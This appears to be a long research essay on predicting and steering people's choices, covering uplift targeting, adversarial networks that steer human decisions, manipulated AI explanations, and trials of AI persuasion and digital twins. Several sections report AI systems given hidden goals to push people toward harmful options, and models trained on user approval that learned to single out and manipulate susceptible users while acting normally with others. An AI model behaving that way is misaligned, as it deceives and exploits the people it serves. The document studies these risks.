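David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the argument depends on a hidden assumption that both sides can finish their calculations. To predict Ines, the publisher has to work out what she will do, including how she will try to work out its forecast. To work out that forecast, Ines has to reproduce the publisher's calculation, including its attempt to predict her.

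Suppose that to finish its calculation, each side needs ten more steps than the other side has. If the publisher has 100 steps and Ines has 90, the publisher finishes and Ines does not, so she cannot discover the forecast in time to defeat it. If Ines has 110 steps, she can finish, but the publisher cannot and has to guess. They cannot both finish, because each would need at least ten more steps than the other.

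With enough computing power, Ines could escape any given publisher's prediction, but another publisher could then have enough to predict her. Scriven's argument needs a single Ines whom no publisher could predict. Lewis and Richardson consider giving her unlimited time, but they show that both sides might then calculate forever, which they deny is possible even in principle.

Their reply is a convincing answer to the claim that some people are unpredictable in principle. But Scriven is still right in practice, since someone who can work out a forecast and wants to defeat it will often succeed. Ines could also do something simpler and toss a coin, which takes hardly any calculation and leaves the publisher with a 50% chance of being right. But she will then sometimes have to cancel a subscription she would rather keep.

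### What this means for covert forecasts

Most people whose choices a company predicts are not in the position Scriven describes. Ines may not know that the newspaper has made a forecast, and she probably can't see its data or run its model. She may also care more about having something to read than about proving the forecast wrong. If so, telling her the forecast might not change her choice.

Secrecy therefore keeps Ines from deliberately defeating a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong because she is inconsistent, receives an unexpected bill or loses interest in the news.

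Acting on a forecast can reveal it. Suppose the newspaper offers a discount only to readers it expects to cancel. Once readers notice, some who had planned to renew may start visiting the cancellation page to get the discount, making those visits a less reliable sign that a reader is about to cancel. Scriven concluded from this problem that a predictor with useful secret information about someone should save it until there is a lot to gain, because using it makes later predictions less likely to succeed.

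## How a model of someone's choices is used to steer them

With a model of how Ines would respond to each thing it could do before Friday, the newspaper can try to steer her in five steps:

1. Fit the model to data on what people did after different actions, such as receiving a discount, a reminder or nothing.
2. Search the possible actions for the one that makes the wanted choice most likely.
3. Take that action.
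4. Observe what she does.
5. Update the model and go back to the search.

The search picks the action a that maximises P(choice | person, a). Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that Ines will renew if the newspaper does nothing, 74% if it emails her a list of the articles she read this year, and 78% if it sends her a fake countdown. The search will pick the countdown because it ranks actions only by their predicted effect. It does not distinguish giving reasons from manipulation unless someone has excluded certain actions beforehand.

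### Uplift for Anna and Ben

When a company can't afford to act on everyone, it also has to decide whom to act on. For that it needs the uplift, which in symbols is:

uplift = P(choice | person, action) − P(choice | person, no action)

Take two invented customers of a shop that is deciding who should get a voucher.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the voucher | 0.90 | 0.30 |
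| Chance of buying with the voucher | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Uplift | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy of the best guess without the voucher | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the best guess with the voucher | 91% | 55% |

The shop can predict Anna's choice more accurately, but a voucher is more likely to change Ben's. Sending vouchers to 100 customers like Anna would bring in one extra sale, compared with 15 for 100 customers like Ben. The voucher also makes Ben harder to predict because it moves his chance of buying closer to 50%, so a company may get worse at predicting people as it gets better at steering them.

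The shop can't observe Ben's own uplift, just as the newspaper can't observe Ines's. The usual solution is to treat a random share of people and compare them with similar people who went untreated. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) sets this out formally. The comparison gives the average uplift among people who share certain recorded characteristics, so the 0.15 for Ben would be an average over customers who look like him in the data.

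### Customers who leave because a company contacted them

Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is most likely to leave and sending those people an offer. In *Retention Futility* (2018), Ascarza used two field experiments to test whether those are the right people to choose. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*). Ascarza then used customers' demographics and past behaviour to estimate how strongly different customers responded.

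Choosing customers by their estimated response, instead of their risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) describes these comparisons as simulations using the experiments' data, so they estimate what each rule would have achieved. The two rules were not run side by side.

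Uplift was clearly negative in an earlier experiment with 65,000 South American mobile phone customers. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, reports that the company encouraged some customers to switch to a plan that would cost them less. Over the next three months, 10% of them left, compared with 6% of those it had not contacted. Ascarza suggests in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* that the message made some people notice how much they were spending. An email about Friday's deadline could also draw Ines's attention to the price, which she has already complained about.

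### How far a plain forecast can go

Athey and colleagues found that forecasts of what people will do anyway can still be useful for steering them, despite what these results might suggest. They analysed a 2017 experiment in which the City University of New York sent text and email reminders to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues estimated how much of this gain the university would have kept if it could have reminded only half of the students.

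| Which half receives the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | About half |
| Students with the highest uplift, estimated directly from the experiment | 68% |
| Students with the highest uplift, estimated from a forecast and a simple formula | 75% |

The best rule started from a forecast of how likely each student was to apply without a reminder, and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a student's chance rises from 3% to 4.4%, from 50% to 60%, or from 97% to 98%, so a reminder raises the chance most for students near 50%. This worked better than directly estimating how much a reminder would raise each student's chance, because students differed only moderately in how they responded and the data on those differences were noisy.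 What students would do without a reminder was much easier to predict.

The best and worst rules therefore both used the same kind of forecast. It took an experiment to show that a university following the common practice of helping the students who seemed most at risk would have done worse than one choosing students at random.

Online advertisers can sometimes choose whom to target by predicting who will buy, without estimating how much an ad would change each person's chance of buying. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, used data on about 14 million users, 85% of whom an advertising company had randomly chosen to target with an ad. They built one model to estimate the ad's effect on each user and another, trained only on the 15% who were not targeted, to predict who would buy without seeing the ad. Targeting the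 users the second model rated most likely to buy produced at least as many purchases as targeting those with the largest estimated effect, whatever share of users the company targeted.

This works if the people most likely to buy are also the ones the ad influences most. For customers like Anna and Ben, the same rule would waste vouchers on Anna.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also point out that a company can make the right decision without an accurate estimate of uplift. Suppose that a voucher pays for itself if it raises the chance of a sale by more than 0.05, and that Ben's true uplift is 0.15. If a model estimates his uplift at 0.40, the shop will correctly send him the voucher. If a model estimates it at 0.04, the shop will wrongly leave him out, even though this estimate is closer to the true value.

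### The choice engineering competition

Vouchers and reminders are single actions. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) presents a game for studying steering over many steps. A player chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a small reward. The designer tries to get the player to pick one of the options, the target, as often as possible, but has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option.

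There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. A designer with a mathematical model of how people learn can search for a good one by computer. Without a model, the designer has to use psychological rules of thumb. For example, the rule that first impressions count suggests placing the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end.

Dan and Loewenstein first tried steering choices on a simulated player that followed Q-learning, a model in which a player keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. A fixed reward schedule is the same for every player, while an adaptive one places each reward based on the player's earlier choices.

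| How the designer placed the rewards | Target chosen, fixed schedule | Target chosen, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb about first impressions | 55% | Not tested |
| Search using the correct model of the player | 64% | 70% |
| Search using a different model, called CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The search clearly beat the rule of thumb when it used the correct model. With the wrong model, it did slightly worse, and letting the schedule adapt to the player didn't help.

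Real people follow neither model exactly, so Dan and Loewenstein invited researchers to submit schedules for a competition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports the results and concludes that using a quantitative model worked best. Technion UK (2025) reports that a schedule based on CATIE did better than those based on Q-learning or intuition.

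*Behind RaCaS*, written by a member of one of the teams, gives a different account. It reports that the competition tested the entries on 3,521 people, and that the team's adaptive schedule beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive. Players chose its target 69.8% of the time. The team designed the schedule without fitting a model. While trying out schedules on colleagues, they noticed that people liked to feel they had worked out the pattern, so they spaced the target's rewards at regular intervals that grew longer as a player stuck with it. If the player switched, the schedule made the pattern less predictable for a while.

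The two accounts would be consistent if the conclusion about quantitative models refers to fixed schedules. Even among fixed schedules, the winner's lead over the same team's schedule, which was also based on psychology, was small and not statistically significant. That team's schedule drew players to the target about 64% of the time. The competition is therefore good evidence that someone can steer people in this game, but weak evidence that steering them requires a mathematical model.

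A schedule that was identical for everyone moved players about 14 percentage points away from an even split, and the best adaptive schedule moved them about 20, which suggests that adapting to the individual added roughly 6 points.

### An adversary trained on simulated people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) automated the design of such schedules. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, to predict people's next choices in a task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. The adversary learned by trial and error over a huge number of simulated games, which would have taken far too long with real people. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new participants.

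| Task | People used to train the model | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options with 25 rewards each | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order |
| Invest with a partner that wants to earn the most | 232 | 209 | The partner earned significantly more than one that repaid at random |
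| Invest with a partner that wants equal earnings | The same 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

The first task was Dan and Loewenstein's game. The adversary tended to place the non-target option's rewards when the model predicted that the player would not choose it, so players rarely found them. Some simulated players tried the non-target option, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then placed a reward on the option they had just left. The adversary's 70% is almost the same as the 69.8% that the competition's psychological schedule achieved, though with different participants.

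In the key-pressing task, people saw 350 shapes and had to avoid pressing the key for one in ten. The adversary could change only the order. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't stay alert for them.

In each of the investment game's ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled sum to pay back. When the researchers trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, so that people invested more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When they trained it to equalise earnings, it repaid more throughout. For instance, if someone invested 10 units, it would return about a third of the tripled 30, leaving both sides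 with 20.

In the two games with rewards or money, the adversary adapted to each person based only on what that person did during the session. It started with no information about the person and used the same model of human choice for everyone. The model's running summary of a player consisted of only ten numbers in the first game and three in the investment game, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*. In the key-pressing task, the adversary did not use people's responses at all, only the position in the sequence and the number of each shape already shown.

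Dezfouli and colleagues did not test an adversary that ignored the player's choices in the first game, so their results don't show how much the adaptation contributed.

The model of the player mattered. An adversary trained against simulated humans led them to the target 76% of the time, while one trained against Q-learning led them there only 58% of the time. Real people were somewhat harder to steer than the simulated ones, at 70%. One possible reason is that the simulation was based on a different group of participants. Another is that an adversary pushes people into situations that were rare in the training data, where the model's predictions are less reliable. Anyone who uses a model to search hard for the best action has this second problem, because some actions will look good only because the model is wrong about them.

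### Changing the explanation and leaving the advice alone

An adviser can also steer people by changing the reasons it gives. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people making yes-or-no judgements with help from an AI system. For each case, the system gave a recommendation and explained it with a score for how much each piece of information had counted for or against it.

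Li and Yin first recorded how people decided when they saw ordinary explanations, and fitted a small neural network to predict those decisions. They then chose a decision to steer people toward, such as judging that men earned more than $50,000 a year and that women did not. A computer adjusted the scores in the explanation step by step until the network predicted that decision. The recommendation stayed the same, and the scores still had to support it overall.

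| What people judged | People used to fit the model | Model's accuracy | People shown hostile explanations | Effect on fairness between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 78 | 74% | 82 | Less fair |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 80 | 79% | 92 | Less fair |
| Whether a text is biased | 72 | 65% | 71 | Less fair |
| Whether a text is toxic | 42 | 76% | 65 | Marginal evidence of less fair |

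Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often people made each kind of mistake about each group, such as how often they wrongly predicted that white and black defendants would reoffend. The effect was significant only for wrong "yes" answers in the first two tasks and the last, and only for wrong "no" answers in the task on biased texts.

The same method could also help people. Li and Yin chose the decision to steer people toward by combining the AI system's answer with people's independent judgements. The altered explanations then made people more accurate in every task except judging toxicity, where they were already doing well.

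People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. But each person saw only one type of explanation. Someone who had seen both, or who knew that tampering was possible, might have been more suspicious.

For each task, Li and Yin fitted a single model to everyone's decisions, so they tailored each explanation to the case, not to the reader. The model for biased texts predicted only 65% of people's decisions, but the explanations built with it changed what people decided. Steering a group on average evidently doesn't require predicting each member's decisions very accurately.

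### What carries over to larger decisions

Participants in these experiments had little reason to resist being steered. Dezfouli and colleagues paid them 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward in the first game. Li and Yin offered a dollar for high accuracy, but their participants were judging strangers and had no stake in the answers. Ines spends her own money and lives with her decision. She can also ask her husband, read a rival paper or wait a day, whereas a player in the reward game learns about the options only through rewards that the adversary controls.

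How often a person makes a choice matters more for steering it than money does. An adaptive schedule can be adjusted after each of 100 choices, but the newspaper has seen Ines renew only twice. It would have to rely on experiments with other subscribers and assume that she responds as similar people do. A short-video app is much closer to the laboratory games, because it can try something and observe the response hundreds of times a day. The games are therefore better evidence about steering what someone watches next than whether she changes her job or her vote.

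Language models greatly widen the search because they can write any number of messages and use a digital twin to guess how a person would respond to each. That guess is a weak point, because models have predicted changes of view less accurately than current views. Errors in the size of an effect would matter less, as long as the twin ranked the messages correctly. For example, Park and colleagues' simulations greatly exaggerated the effects of psychological treatments, but exaggerating every message's effect by the same factor would not change which message ranked first.

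None of the laboratory studies gave the system a record of the person from before the session. A model of people in general, sometimes combined with a few minutes of the person's behaviour, was still enough to shift small choices. A test that measured only the gain from personal data would miss this ability. A chatbot could also use it on a new user, because it receives a reply after every message and can change its approach during the conversation.

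## Whether knowing the person makes persuasion more effective

In the experiments on steering, a model of people in general was often enough to shift small choices. If three years of Ines's reading history would not help the newspaper write her a more persuasive email, then skill at predicting her choices is a poor early sign of an ability to manipulate her.

To test whether knowing a person makes persuasion more effective, researchers need two groups who hear about the same subject from the same persuader, with the persuader knowing something about each person in only one group. Many trials of AI persuasion instead compare a model with human persuaders, or with no persuasion at all. Those trials show how persuasive the model is, but not whether personal data helped.

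### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected people who had Liked pages associated with a high or low score on one trait.

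In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, the advertisement for extraverts had the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the one for introverts had "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something after seeing the advertisement that matched their presumed personality as after seeing the other one. Purchases are a better measure than stated opinions, but they were rare. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people.

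In another campaign, people the researchers presumed to be introverted saw either the standard advertisement for a puzzle game or one written for introverts. The version for introverts led to about 1.2 times as many installations. The campaign did not include extraverts, so the new wording may have been better for everyone.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised the more basic objection that Facebook does not show advertisements at random. Its system targets the people most likely to respond to each one, so the people who saw the matching advertisement may have differed in other ways from those who saw the mismatched one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

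In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages aimed at people with a particular psychological profile, such as an iPhone advertisement for an extravert. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, participants tended to find messages more persuasive when the messages matched their own profile. The main measure was people's own opinion of the messages, which is weaker evidence than purchases. The profiles also came from questionnaires, and a company that inferred them from online traces would match many people to the wrong message.

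### Trials with a few facts about each person

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) also tested tailored arguments on political opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated a proposition online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

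In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested single messages instead of debates. Their software put people's answers about their demographics and politics into GPT-4's instructions, and GPT-4 wrote each person a message on one of four issues. Some of the 8,587 participants instead received a message that GPT-4 had written without this information.

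A much larger trial led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. It tested several ways to make a model more persuasive, including giving it information about the person it was talking to.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested existing advertisements, rather than messages written by a language model, on one group of Americans. They used machine learning to work out which advertisement most persuaded each kind of person, then used the results to choose advertisements for new people. This comes closer to targeting by uplift than the other trials do, because the choice depended on measured responses.

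| Trial | What the persuader used | Compared with | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts | A human opponent without the facts | 81% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political facts | The same model without them | 4.83 points with the facts, 6.20 without |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Personal information | The same models without it | About 0.4 points more |
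| Tappin and colleagues | One or more characteristics | The best single advertisement, or one picked at random | At least 70% larger on average |

The most alarming-looking result, Salvi and colleagues' 81%, compares GPT-4 with a human, so it combines the benefit of the six facts with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over human opponents was smaller and not statistically significant. But both estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161% for the 81%, so the gap between them does not establish that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

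Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored and untailored messages more directly. The tailored ones did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The larger trial found that tailoring helped, but far less than further training, which made models up to 51% more persuasive, or better instructions, which made them up to 27% more persuasive.

Tappin and colleagues found a limited advantage, mainly on one of the two issues they studied. Using more than one characteristic to choose the advertisement brought no detectable further gain. The advantage was smaller in a second study, where the system chose which policy to talk to each person about.

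### What the most persuasive models relied on

Newer models have beaten expert human persuaders in trials that did not test the effect of using personal data. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the trials on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters who had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues.

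The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether speed explained the lead by making an AI system write short messages at a human pace, which did not change the information it had about the person. The slowed system did no better than the debaters, who by then had also received eight hours of coaching on how the AI had beaten them.

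The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations from only 13 groups, but they fit the result of slowing the AI down.

Adapting to the other person did not help the human persuaders much either. They said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

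The same team also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. On average, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

Donations matter here because opinions and behaviour do not always change together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The trials in the table measured only opinions, so they do not show whether tailoring would have a larger effect on an action such as renewing a subscription.

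The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation trial, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In the trials so far, people had agreed to read a message or hold a conversation about the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while others used an ordinary chatbot. Some of the people with the ordinary chatbot then had one openly persuasive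 conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Part of the gap may be because the open conversation took place at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

The hidden persuader used one fact about each person, their existing view, to decide which side to argue. No group's chatbot had more or less information than that, so the experiment does not show what a fuller record would have added. The results show that persuasion depends heavily on getting someone to discuss the subject at all. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world.

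A model of the person might help with that problem, for example by predicting when Ines is likely to welcome a conversation about her subscription. The trials of tailored messages did not test this, because the researchers had already arranged for people to see the message.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

Most of these trials are about persuasion in general, which includes giving people good reasons. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied manipulation specifically. They asked 233 people to rate four options in imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. One option was best for the person described, and the other three were harmful in different ways. A harmful fitness tracker, for instance, might have a low price but an expensive subscription.

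Participants then talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. In one group, the model had instructions to help. In the second, it had a hidden goal of steering participants towards one of the harmful options, and in the third it had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

According to the paper's abstract, 62.3% of ratings in financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option with the manipulative model, compared with 35.8% with the helpful one. The results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, but the effect is large either way. In emotional situations, the shares were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list of tactics made little difference to these rates.

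All three versions of the model received the participant's personality scores from a ten-question test, and the manipulative versions were also instructed to consider weaknesses associated with those traits, so the manipulation may have been tailored. The trial shows that a hidden goal made a large difference when the model had the scores, but it cannot show whether the scores helped, because every group had them.

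The decisions were also hypothetical. Someone advising an imaginary shopper may defer to an assistant more readily than someone spending their own money. In the financial tasks, 13.2% of people who talked to the manipulative model mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. With the list of tactics, that rose to 28.9%, so the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice.

### Why a few facts add so little

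Suppose a newspaper has two emails asking subscribers to renew, one about the price and one about its reporting. Half the subscribers respond better to the first and half to the second. The better email for a subscriber raises their chance of renewing by 6 percentage points, and the other raises it by 4. The average gain is 5 points if everyone gets the same email and 6 if each subscriber gets the better one for them.

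In practice it has to guess. Let q be the share of readers for whom it picks the better email:

average gain = q × 6 + (1 − q) × 4

A personality estimate about as accurate as the best ones from Facebook Likes places someone on the correct side of the average 63% of the time. If the newspaper picked emails with that accuracy, the average gain would be 0.63 × 6 + 0.37 × 4 = 5.26 points, about a quarter of a point more than without tailoring.

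How much tailoring appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. If the newspaper sent each person the email it thought was worse for them, the average gain would be 4.74 points. The tailored emails beat this by 0.52 points, twice their lead over sending everyone the same email. The beauty campaign compared matching advertisements with mismatched ones, which makes tailoring look more useful than it would be to a company that would otherwise show everyone the same advertisement.

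One reason the benefit can be small is that the persuader may know too little about the person to guess well. In Park and colleagues' survey test, demographic facts were much less useful than a full record. Several of the trials that found little benefit from tailoring used the kind of demographic and political facts that predict individuals poorly. These trials are good evidence about tailoring based on such facts, but much weaker evidence about tailoring based on a detailed model of the person.

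The other is that people may respond to a message in much the same way. If both emails raised every reader's chance of renewing by 5 points, even perfect knowledge of Ines would not help the newspaper choose between them. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 14 characteristics of their participants, and only starting opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. This result is about the AI's lead, not its total effect, but it suggests there were few large differences between people to exploit.

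Conversation narrows the gap between a model that starts with data about a person and one that doesn't, because people reveal things about themselves as they talk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person's replies, although a conversation also lets the model make more arguments.

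Making many arguments can replace knowing the person. Hackenburg and colleagues offer one possible explanation for their results, which is that a longer list of claims is more likely to include the one that a particular person finds convincing. A model that can make 37 claims would therefore benefit less from knowing the person than a human canvasser who has time for only five and must choose which to make.

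Small trials are also likely to miss small benefits. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, aimed for 300 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, so the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 1,600 per group.

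### Richer records: a bank and a group of smokers

A bank has tried tailoring with much more data than age and politics. Researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman built digital twins of its customers from their account and spending data, and used the twins to help choose how to present two offers. About 330,000 customers took part. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, compared with the bank's usual approach, 6% more customers took up a credit card and 25% more moved their salary payments to the bank. The credit card result was only marginally significant.

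These increases are relative. If 2% of customers normally accepted each offer, a 6% increase would raise the share to 2.12% and a 25% increase to 2.5%. That could still be worth a lot of money to a bank. Unlike most of the trials above, this one measured what customers did.

However, customers in the twin group also received more varied messages, and some of the new messages may have been better than the old one for nearly everybody. If so, the bank could have sent them out at random and still seen an improvement. To isolate the value of prediction, it would have needed another group that received the same mix of messages, but with each message sent to the wrong customer. Nordqvist also points out that Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors.

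*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction step on its own. It used data from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten messages about quitting. On a five-point scale, they rated the quality of each message's content and how much it would help them cope with cravings or quit. A language model acting as a smoker's "digital twin" received a profile of that smoker and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three.

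| What the model received | Exact rating predicted |
|---|---|
| Personal characteristics only, conventional machine learning | At most 38% |
| Personal characteristics, with or without examples from other smokers, language model | At most 39% |
| Profile and seven earlier ratings, best digital twins | 45–49% |

A person's own earlier ratings evidently contain information that a list of their characteristics does not. The prediction here is about how someone will respond to a message, so it is closer to what a manipulator needs than the predictions in most tests of digital twins.

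But some of the gain may come from learning how generous a person is with ratings. Suppose Ines has rated seven emails from the newspaper and called six of them "very good". A model that predicts "very good" for the next three will probably be right most of the time, but the newspaper couldn't use those predictions to choose which email to send. A rule that repeated each smoker's usual rating would be a good baseline for separating knowledge of a smoker's generosity from knowledge of which messages they prefer, but none of the baselines in the table used it. The conventional models learned from the same seven ratings per smoker, but they based each prediction only on the smoker's characteristics.

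The ratings also don't measure behaviour directly. Han and colleagues cite research linking ratings of such messages to later changes in belief and sometimes to quitting, but their own test recorded only which messages smokers said would help. A smoker can sincerely rate a message as helpful and continue to smoke.

### Finding the people who can be swayed

Knowing the person may be more useful for choosing whom to manipulate than for choosing what to say. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Only some of the users would reward manipulative or harmful answers.

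Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. The researchers had not told the models to do this. Training rewarded approval, and the models could get more of it by predicting who would approve of a manipulative answer.

Simulated users are probably easier for a model to understand than real ones, because a researcher has decided in advance what makes them susceptible. But real people also differ in ways a model might detect. In Sabour and colleagues' financial tasks, for example, participants with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to shift towards harmful options.

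Trials of personalised messages report averages, so they would have trouble detecting targeting that works on only a few people. If personal data made a message 20 points more effective for 2% of people and changed nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.4 points, about the advantage in the largest trial. The average would also rise by 0.4 points if everyone moved by that extra amount, which would be much less worrying. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to look for the few people who moved a lot, and a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

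## Whether developers should test for this ability

Several of the largest AI developers already list harmful manipulation among the serious risks of their models, though they treat it more tentatively than biological weapons or hacking. Testing how well a model predicts a particular person's choices would add to what they measure now.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets out how the company tests its most advanced models. It lists critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google takes precautions. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts as people interact with it, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without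 generative AI.

Google labels the level "exploratory" and warns that the level may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It recommends protecting a model at this level against theft as strongly as one that could greatly help with cyberattacks. It argues against stricter protection because the harm would come more slowly and society has other ways to defend itself.

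Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model passes an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response. A precursor test could be used for these alerts, but the framework doesn't specify which results would trigger one for manipulation.

### Testing manipulation on 10,101 people

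According to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests on the method that Akbulut and colleagues developed. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The participants were 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Each person first rated their view from 0 to 100, for example on how much of an imaginary £1,000 to put in a risky fund instead of a steady one. About a third then read cards that mostly argued for one side. The rest talked for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, while for the other half it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or make things up.

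Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. One put no money at stake, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. The other meant giving up or risking part of a bonus payment. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, funds and supplements involved, and told participants so at the end.

| What participants did | Public policy | Finance | Health |
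|---|---|---|---|
| Held their first view more strongly | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the version with tactics did best | The version with only a goal did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the version with tactics beat the cards |
| Made a free commitment | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
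| Committed money | No detectable difference | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference |

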